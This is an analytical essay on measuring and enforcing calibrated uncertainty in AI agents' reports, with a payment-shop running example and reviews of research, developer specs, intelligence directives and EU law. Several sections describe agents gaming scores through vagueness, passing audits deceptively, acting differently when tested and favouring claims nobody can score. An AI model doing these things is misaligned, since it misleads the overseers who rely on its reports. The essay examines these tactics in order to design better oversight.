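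The model first learns from examples to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of..." in its text. Reinforcement learning then rewards text that lets a reader give calibrated answers to related questions. When Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way, it was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate, in both automated and human evaluations.

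At the shop, a reader would see only the agent's report, then put a probability on questions like "Will any refund fail this week?" The reader's answers would be scored against the log. Suppose 10% of changes break refunds and the reader knows it. The reader has little reason to move from 10% after reading "There may be some issues in certain cases", but good reason to move after reading "There is a 60% chance that refunds will fail". If the agent's estimate is sound, the clear report lowers the reader's expected squared error by (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25.

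So this reward penalizes vagueness without anyone having to define it. A list of hedge words like the one in *ClaimDiff-RL* would miss "some issues in certain cases", but a reader who has to give a number would notice the vagueness.

Training needs far more readings of the agent's writing than people could supply, so in practice a model has to do the reading. Models don't interpret "possible" as people do, so the agent could end up writing for that model's quirks. The questions also have to come from someone other than the agent. If they only concern card payments, the agent isn't penalized for being vague about refunds.

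### Making the claim broader

All these methods attach a probability to a claim. An unsure model can instead broaden the claim, as Jiang and colleagues' conformal linguistic calibration does with the date of Brexit. Suppose a model answers "What is the largest US city?" 100 times and says Los Angeles 50 times, New York 30 times and Chicago 20 times. The system can then choose among three claims.

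| Answers covered | Share of tries | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 50% | "Los Angeles" |
| Los Angeles, New York | 80% | "A coastal city" |
| Los Angeles, New York, Chicago | 100% | "A city with over two million people" |

Each set contains the one before it, so each claim is safer and less informative than the last. "Los Angeles" is wrong, but "a coastal city" is right. (It is right even for someone who meant area, since the largest city by area is Sitka, on the coast of Alaska.)

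To choose its row, the system tests each cut-off, such as "cover at least 70% of the tries", on other questions whose answers are known. It keeps one that makes the resulting claims accurate enough to meet a target. Here a cut-off of 70% would give "a coastal city". The word "conformal" refers to this step, which guarantees the accuracy target on new questions as long as they resemble the old ones.

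On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than GPT-4o, which answers about 38% correctly. That comparison isn't fair, because the smaller model gave less specific answers. Abstaining is a more interesting comparison. At matched settings, making claims broader improved accuracy much more than declining to answer the least certain questions did, and every question still got an answer.

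Making a claim broader can also make it vague. Asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first said Kiev, which was wrong. Its broadest version, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", counted as right, but "major" has no exact threshold. Similarly, one of the researchers checked 55 rewritten claims by hand and had to leave out two because their wording depended on a judgment, such as whether somebody was a famous chemist. Numbers and dates are safer to broaden, because a range has exact limits.

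Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, apply the idea to whole reports. Their system splits a draft into claims, then keeps each claim, replaces it with a less specific one, or removes it, depending on how well the evidence supports it. If the evidence shows that two countries signed an agreement in Geneva but not when, the system keeps the city and removes the year.

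They tested it on drafts that GPT-5.4 wrote in response to 2,280 prompts. The share of claims that were supported rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the drafts kept 93.8% of their detail, counting a coarse claim as 0.6 of a specific one. Their overall score uses the same weights for supported claims, gives omissions 0, and subtracts 1 point for each unsupported claim. Most of the improvement in this score came from deleting weak claims, which raised it from 0.846 to 0.902. Also allowing coarser claims raised it to 0.913.

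Huang and colleagues warn that such a system could make weak models look trustworthy "through vagueness alone", so they want developers to report both how much detail survives and how much of it has support. This is sensible, but their own measure counts every coarse claim as 0.6, however coarse it is. "Between 0 and 50 payments will fail" and "There may be some issues in certain cases" would get the same score, even though the second carries no risk of being wrong. Training a model on this score would therefore push it toward the emptiest sentences that still count as claims.

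### A guarantee that silence can meet

A system can satisfy a guarantee even more easily by omitting claims than by making them vague. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) studied systems that search for documents in several steps and then answer from them. A filter scores each claim by how closely it matches the documents and deletes claims that score below a cut-off. They used questions with known answers to set the cut-off so that 95% of the filtered responses should contain no unsupported claim.

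The filter met that standard mostly by deleting every claim in a response, since an empty response contains nothing unsupported. When GPT-4o-mini answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from more than one document, 97.20% of the filtered responses met the standard, but only 10.80% had any claims left. About 89 of every 100 responses therefore passed because they were blank, and about 8 passed because all their remaining claims were supported.

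After filtering, only 78.48% of the non-empty responses were fully supported. Before filtering, the figure ranged from 55.6% to 76.0% across the six combinations of model and test. So a user who saw only the remaining answers and trusted the 95% figure would badly overestimate how often they were fully supported.

Each test had only 60 questions, half of which were used to set the cut-off. About three non-empty responses remained in each trial, although the researchers repeated the split 100 times. The result was also different on TriviaQA, an easier test for this system, where 48.43% of the same model's responses passed the filter and 95.05% of those were fully supported.

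Anyone can at least count the blank pages. If the system had to write a sentence every time, it could meet the guarantee just as well with a vague phrase like "some issues in certain cases", and nobody could count how often it did so.

### Pinning down the event

The scale defines the word "likely" but doesn't require the event to be specific, so even a perfectly trained agent could write "It is likely that there will be some issues." The IPCC findings that nothing could refute had the same problem.

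Forecasting tournaments define events with resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. Even the agent's flat claim, "No payment will fail in the first week because of this change", needs such criteria.

| Part of the claim | What it leaves open | A criterion that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "payment" | Do refunds count? | Every card payment and refund in the log |
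| "fail" | Is a late payment a failure? | Rejected, or more than five minutes late |
| "in the first week" | When does the week start? | From release until the same time seven days later |
| "because of this change" | Who decides on the cause? | The error record names a file that the change touched |

The supervisor should write these criteria, or at least approve them, before the release. If the agent writes them alone, it can choose criteria that its change is bound to meet. Precise criteria can also miss what matters. For example, if the log doesn't record customers who gave up at the checkout, the claim can come true while the shop loses sales. Writing the criteria takes time, so it makes sense only for the few claims on which the release depends.

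For everything else, the supervisor can ask the agent to restate its claim in a form that the supervisor could disprove by checking the log. The agent then has three decent options: a definite claim, a broad claim with a clear limit, or "I don't know". If it gives another vague sentence, the supervisor should treat that as no answer. Asking takes almost no effort, and another model can do it automatically. The agent should attach a number to the new version, though, because models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they rewrite it.

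The shop could check whether a restatement is precise enough by inventing a few logs, some good and some bad, and having two other models separately judge whether each log would make the statement true or false. If the models keep disagreeing, the statement is still too vague. A developer could build this test into the reward.

A cleverer speaker may sound precise and change the meaning of a word later. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported this problem in 2020 from tests of debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In the trials, which used people as debaters, those defending a wrong answer could use an ambiguous term, wait for the objection, and then say they had meant something else.

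Their remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't shape its answer to fit them. If its answer contradicts what the opponent says now, the judge can see that the opponent has changed its position.

A saved conversation with a language model, unlike one with a person, can be rerun from any point. Suppose the agent wrote "Payments will be stable", and three payments then went through ten minutes late. The agent now says that "stable" only ever meant no rejected payments. A critic can run several copies of the agent from just after it wrote the sentence and ask each one, "Would a payment that arrives ten minutes late count against this?" If most say yes, the agent has changed what it meant by "stable". If they split evenly, the word never had a settled meaning, and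 it is better to learn that before the release.

A copy can still dodge the question ("it depends on the context"), so the judge has to hold evasions against the agent. Cross-examination also doesn't prevent another trick, which can work even when every term is clear. Later in 2020, Barnes described debates in which one side built an argument so long and tangled that the honest side knew it was wrong but couldn't find the flawed step.

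### When no answer ever arrives

The shop finds out within a week whether a claim was right. For many claims that matter to overseers, such as "This design will be easier to maintain" or "The old code would have failed by now", nobody ever finds out, so a scoring rule can't be applied to them.

The simplest hope is that a model trained on questions with known answers will stay calibrated on questions without them. Results from Damani and colleagues give this some support, since RLCR more than halved calibration error on unfamiliar tests compared with training for correctness alone. But those tests used factual, mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. A forecast about maintenance is less like the training questions than any of these, and nobody could measure the calibration error on such forecasts.

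A supervisor can sometimes replace the big claim with smaller ones that can be checked later. "Easier to maintain" might become "The next change to the refund code will take less than two days." The agent's record on such claims is some evidence of its judgment, though a poor design can still meet several of them.

Other answers take a lot of work to find. Two engineers might need a week to establish whether the old code would have failed. The shop can then investigate one claim in twenty, chosen at random after the agent has given its probabilities, and score only those. Because the agent can't tell which claims will be scored, it still does best by stating its real belief on all of them. However, it learns more slowly from so few scores.

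An overseer can find some errors in an agent's probabilities without knowing the correct answers. If the agent gives 70% to one cause of an outage and 60% to another, and only one of them can be the cause, it has made a mistake, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues ran this check on their models. On the kind of question it had trained on, the RLCR model's confidence in rival answers added up to about 100%. On other kinds, the total was higher, though closer to 100% than for the model trained only to be correct. Passing the check is weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate, since an agent that always gives 50% to each of two rival causes will pass.

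The remaining option is to train a model to match labels from a panel of experts, as Lacombe and colleagues did with the IPCC's confidence levels. Such a model learns what the experts would have written, which is useful if they were well calibrated. But if they tended to write "medium confidence" to avoid criticism, the model will learn to do that too.

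## Requiring a standard by rule, and checking compliance

Most overseers can't train the models they oversee. The shop gets its agent from a developer, so what the agent writes about its own work depends mainly on the developer's rules. The shop can add its own instructions, and in some fields a regulator can add more. The American intelligence directive is the only rule now in force that contains a likelihood scale, and its drafters wrote it for human analysts.

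### What developers ask of their own models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to be "calibrated" in two ways. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and it should hedge faithfully by avoiding "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

The constitution also condemns "epistemic cowardice", a kind of strategic vagueness that it defines as giving "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people". An agent that writes "There may be some issues in certain cases" because such sentences scored well in training doesn't clearly fit that definition. It isn't avoiding controversy, and if training favoured the phrase, the vagueness isn't deliberate. In any case, an auditor couldn't establish the agent's motive from a payment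 log.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no scores attached, but we can try some. Suppose the five outcomes earn 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −2 points. For a model whose answer has a chance p of being right,

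expected score of a confident answer = p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

expected score of a hedged answer = 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5.

The model scores best by saying "I don't know" when its confidence is below 50%, hedging between 50% and 75%, and answering without a hedge above that. The scores therefore turn the ranking into a crude likelihood scale with three terms, and they give "I think" a definite meaning that it would otherwise lack.

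The ranking doesn't include vague statements. If a grader always counts "some issues in certain cases" as a hedged right answer, it always scores 0.5. A specific hedge can never score higher than that on average, and a flat claim does so only if it is more than 83% likely to be right. Counting the vague statement as no answer would remove this advantage. One example in the Model Spec gives some support to this approach. In it, a model breaks the rules if it responds to the question of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports by calling it a complex question with many perspectives.

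By default, OpenAI's models should express uncertainty with conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. This is the opposite of what the shop needs, but the shop can ask for percentages. For uncertain quantities, the document already recommends imprecise but clear statements, so "100-150 species" is an acceptable answer about ice-age extinctions, while "127 species" is a violation. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* describe a section added in August 2026, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but mention no change to the default on percentages.

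OpenAI tests whether its models follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

That is fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to measure how well a model follows any one rule. Guo and Wolfe describe the results as low-resolution. The public test also leaves out agents, which OpenAI checks internally. The main thing to check would be how often a model is right when it says "I think", and a grader that sees one reply at a time can't tell whether that is 60% of the time or 90%.

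### Intelligence reports that a model helped to write

The American directive, ICD 203, applies to "each analytic product" of the intelligence agencies, and ODNI makes no exception for passages that a model drafted. The word "likely" in such a passage therefore has to mean a 55% to 80% chance. The directive places duties on analysts and agency heads but sets no requirements for the software. If a model writes "likely" for a 90% chance and the analyst copies the sentence, the report misstates the odds without anyone noticing.

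*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center by a serving intelligence analyst, points out that the directive doesn't explicitly discuss technology. Two of the directive's clauses, which tell analysts to describe the quality of their methods and to watch for bias, are broad enough to cover AI tools. But analysts don't always know when an AI tool has processed the material they rely on.

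McMahon's proposed amendment would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This is sensible, since somebody has to answer for the report, but it may be hard to comply with. McMahon cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own, and an analyst who has done that can't really explain why the text uses "likely" rather than "very likely".

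The same paper sets out what an AI tool would need to meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. One of them, for instance, separates facts from judgments, so a tool that summarizes a surveillance report should say that the driver ran red lights before it says that the driver was evasive. McMahon picked the two standards that seemed easiest to test and didn't examine the one on uncertainty. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is an open research question from the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing. It concerns how to verify that language models meet the directive's standards of objectivity, political independence and traceable sources, and it doesn't mention uncertainty either.

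This is a strange omission, because the likelihood terms are probably the easiest part of the directive to check by machine. A short program could find the probability words in a draft and reject any that aren't among the 14 approved ones. It could also flag sentences that combine a likelihood with a confidence level, which the directive forbids.

Checking whether "likely" was the right word is harder, because reviewers need to know what happened. Each agency must already review its reports against the standards and send ODNI a yearly account, and ODNI prepares findings for Congress. Accuracy is one of the standards, but the directive doesn't require anyone to count how many "likely" forecasts came true. If agencies kept that count and marked which judgments began with a model, the existing reviews could cover both human and AI authors.

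### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in eight areas such as hiring, education and policing. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output, and to include accuracy figures and known limits in the instructions. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to overtrust it, and override it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

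None of the three articles prescribes words for uncertainty. An accuracy figure in a manual describes the system's overall performance, so it can't help an overseer decide which output to doubt. One could argue that Article 14 obliges providers to define "possible", because nobody can correctly interpret the word without a definition. This is a generous reading, and no court can test it until the duties apply.

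Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation has delayed the start of the high-risk duties in the eight areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk duties follow in August 2028. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, but they concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI, not how sure the AI is. An agent that edits a shop's payment code would probably fall outside the eight areas.

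No law or technical standard seems to prescribe uncertainty language for AI systems. The American standards agency NIST has principles for explainable AI, which McMahon wants intelligence agencies to adopt. Under the principles, a system should operate only when it is sufficiently confident in its output, but they prescribe no terms for expressing that confidence. The nearest precedent is the European Commission's guideline for medicine leaflets, whose terms most lay readers misread.

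The best-known proposal for a legal or professional standard is more general. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, suggests that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a system should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. This rule is easier to apply than a ban on lying because it doesn't require proof of intent. Institutions would evaluate systems before release and again while they are in use.

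A rule against falsehoods doesn't prevent vagueness, because "There may be some issues in certain cases" is hardly ever false. *TruthfulQA*, which Evans co-wrote, had the same problem and addressed it by scoring informativeness separately. Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship. That danger seems smaller for a standard about forecasts, because an official has much less room for politics when comparing a forecast with a payment log than when ruling on disputed history.

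### A standard someone could enforce

A workable rule needs six parts. The shop could put them in its contract with the developer, and an agency or regulator could adopt much the same list.

| Part of the rule | At the shop | The evasion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | The seven American terms | A private meaning for "likely" |
| A number beside the word | "Likely (70%)" | Using the whole width of a band |
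| A stated event and date | "No card payment or refund will fail because of this change before noon on 14 March" | Arguing later about what counts as an issue |
| A log that the agent can't edit | The claim goes in before the release | Rewording after the event |
| Later scoring | A program compares each claim with the payment records | Remembering only the successes |
| A charge for claims that nobody can score | Extra points off for "some issues in certain cases" | Vagueness |

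The supervisor should choose the questions and can score the system's numbers with the squared-error rule, giving a penalty of 0.25 for each "I don't know". A vague answer should get a slightly larger penalty, say 0.35, so that admitting ignorance always brings a smaller penalty than disguising it.

A much harsher charge would backfire, because judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly calls a clear claim vague 5% of the time. An agent that is 90% sure, and says so, then expects to lose

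0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05 × charge.

With a penalty of 0.35, that comes to about 0.10, well below the penalty for "I don't know". With a penalty of 10, it comes to about 0.59, and the agent does better by saying "I don't know" to everything. A claim that was clear in advance but couldn't be scored, perhaps because logging was down that day, should carry no penalty.

Charges in the shop's log also don't change a model that has finished training. They matter if the developer gets a lower fee or loses a certificate because of them, or trains the next version on the log.

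### An audit of "likely"

Suppose the log holds 100 claims that the agent marked "likely", and 70 came true. The directive's band runs from 55% to 80%, so this looks fine, but some of it could be luck. If n is the number of claims and r the share that came true, an approximate 95% interval for the agent's underlying rate is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

The interval here is 0.70 ± 0.09, or 61% to 79%. It lies entirely inside the band, so the agent passes. With 20 claims, of which 14 came true, the interval is 50% to 90%, which is too wide to show whether the agent passes.

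Even 100 claims often leave the matter open.

| True out of 100 | 95% interval | Verdict on "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 34–54% | Fails, overconfident |
| 60 | 50–70% | Undecided |
| 70 | 61–79% | Passes |
| 80 | 72–88% | Undecided |
| 88 | 82–94% | Fails, too cautious |

The agent clearly passes only if between 65 and 71 of its claims come true, and clearly fails only if 45 or fewer, or 87 or more, do. With 1,000 claims, anything from 581 to 774 passes. Narrower bands need more data. "Roughly even chance" covers 45% to 55%, and an agent whose claims come true exactly half the time needs about 385 of them before the interval fits inside that band. A rule therefore has to specify what happens in undecided cases. A regulator might keep a medical system on probation until it passes, while the shop might keep using its agent until it clearly fails.

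The formula also assumes that the claims are independent. If the 100 claims came from 20 releases with five claims each, one bad release could make all five of its claims wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between claims in the same release, the 100 claims carry only as much information as 33 independent ones. The interval then widens to 54% to 86%, which is again too wide to settle whether an agent that seemed to pass meets the standard.

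A deceptive agent, or just a badly trained one, can pass a compliance check without using "likely" to mean a 55% to 80% chance. Suppose it calls 100 claims "likely", but 60 of them have a 50% chance of being true and the other 40 are certain. About 30 of the first group and all 40 of the second will turn out to be true. The overall rate of about 70% is within the required range, even though none of the individual probabilities were.

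Scoring each claim exposes this. If the agent puts 70% on all 100, its average squared error is 0.21. If it had put 50% on the coin tosses and 100% on the certainties, the error would have been 0.15. The auditor doesn't know which claims were which, but can compare the agent's error with that of a second model answering the same questions. A large gap would suggest that the agent either is hiding what it knows or doesn't know much.

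### Testing a model and testing an analyst

A Canadian intelligence unit took about six years to produce the 1,514 forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored, but a model could answer that many questions in an afternoon. The shop could have the agent forecast the results of old code changes, with the payment logs hidden, and collect a large sample before the agent touches live code. The test should only use changes whose results the model can't have seen in training, because otherwise its forecasts will look better than they are.

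Enforcement should be easier too, since a program can reject the agent's "serious possibility" every time, without the worries about rank that held back Kent's drafters. A model also has no career to protect, so it need not be vague to avoid blame. But as the break-even formula showed, a badly designed training score can push it toward vagueness just as effectively.

An analyst builds a record over years, but an update can make a model's record out of date overnight. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 to reduce, among other things, unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing, and changed its tone again on 16 March. Any figures from February for how often the model's "likely" claims proved true would have needed checking twice within a month. The shop's contract should require the developer to announce such updates, and the shop should rerun its replays after each one.

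A model may also do better in the audit than in real use, either because the developer trained it on the audit's questions or because it recognizes the format and answers more carefully. The auditor can check for this by also scoring a random sample of claims from real use. If 70 of 100 "likely" claims turn out to be true in the audit and 50 of 100 do in real use, the gap is 20 points, give or take 13. A gap that large is probably not due to chance, though it could arise because the questions in real use were harder.

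The most awkward problem is that vagueness can move to parts of the report the rule doesn't cover. The agent could log "Likely (70%) that no payment will fail" and then add, two paragraphs later, that behaviour may differ in some configurations. That sentence will look like a warning if payments fail and be forgotten if they don't. The contract can specify that only logged claims count as warnings or assurances. The shop could also give one model the logged claims alone and another the full report, and ask both for the chance of a failed payment. If the second model's estimate is regularly 15 percentage points higher, the unscored text is conveying doubts that belong in the log.

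### Objections to a required standard

British guidance keeps numbers out of intelligence reports to avoid false precision, which is a worry with AI agents too. The rule can let an agent write "60% to 70%" instead of "62%", or round to the nearest ten. Overseers can eventually use the log to judge how much precision is justified. If the agent's 60% claims come true as often as its 70% claims, it should use coarser numbers.

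Valentine (2026) makes a different complaint in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. When an expert states a probability, most listeners assume that an established procedure produced it, as with rain forecasts or surgical odds. Valentine imagines a financial adviser who puts the chance of a portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser honestly believed the figure. A model that writes "70%" could easily mislead a supervisor in the same way, since people expect computers to have calculated their numbers.

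Valentine considers several remedies, including a full explanation of where the number came from, which people usually leave out when they quote the number, and a return to vague words, which loses the estimate. The shop has a better option because it controls the log's format. It can print the basis beside the number, as in "70%, judgment only, no test covers refunds", along with the agent's record, as in "of 140 earlier claims at 70%, 95 came true". A good record is a decent substitute for a method, but it can't support the adviser's 0.05%. An event that rare should happen once in 2,000 cases, so a log of a few hundred can't distinguish 0.05% from 0.5%. For very small risks, the agent should have to show a calculation or say that it has none.

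Percentages would also be a nuisance in ordinary conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot which film to watch doesn't want a probability with a resolution date, so OpenAI's preference for "I think" is reasonable there. A required standard should cover only statements an overseer will act on, for example by approving a release or signing off on a diagnosis. The Model Spec's test, whether the uncertainty should change what the user does, is a reasonable way to identify them. The shop might need three logged claims per release, and everything else the agent writes could stay informal.

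The objection about claims that never resolve is harder to answer, because nobody will ever log whether the old code would have failed, and a standard that scores only resolved claims could push an agent towards claims that don't resolve. The auditor can at least publish the share of logged claims that remain open. If that share rises from 10% to 40% after the rule comes in, the agent or its developer has probably learned to favour claims that won't be scored. The negligence test from *Truthful AI* may help with these open claims, because a panel can judge whether a claim was reasonable on the evidence available when the agent made it. Panels are slow and their members disagree, so the shop would have to save them for the few unresolved claims that led to an expensive decision.
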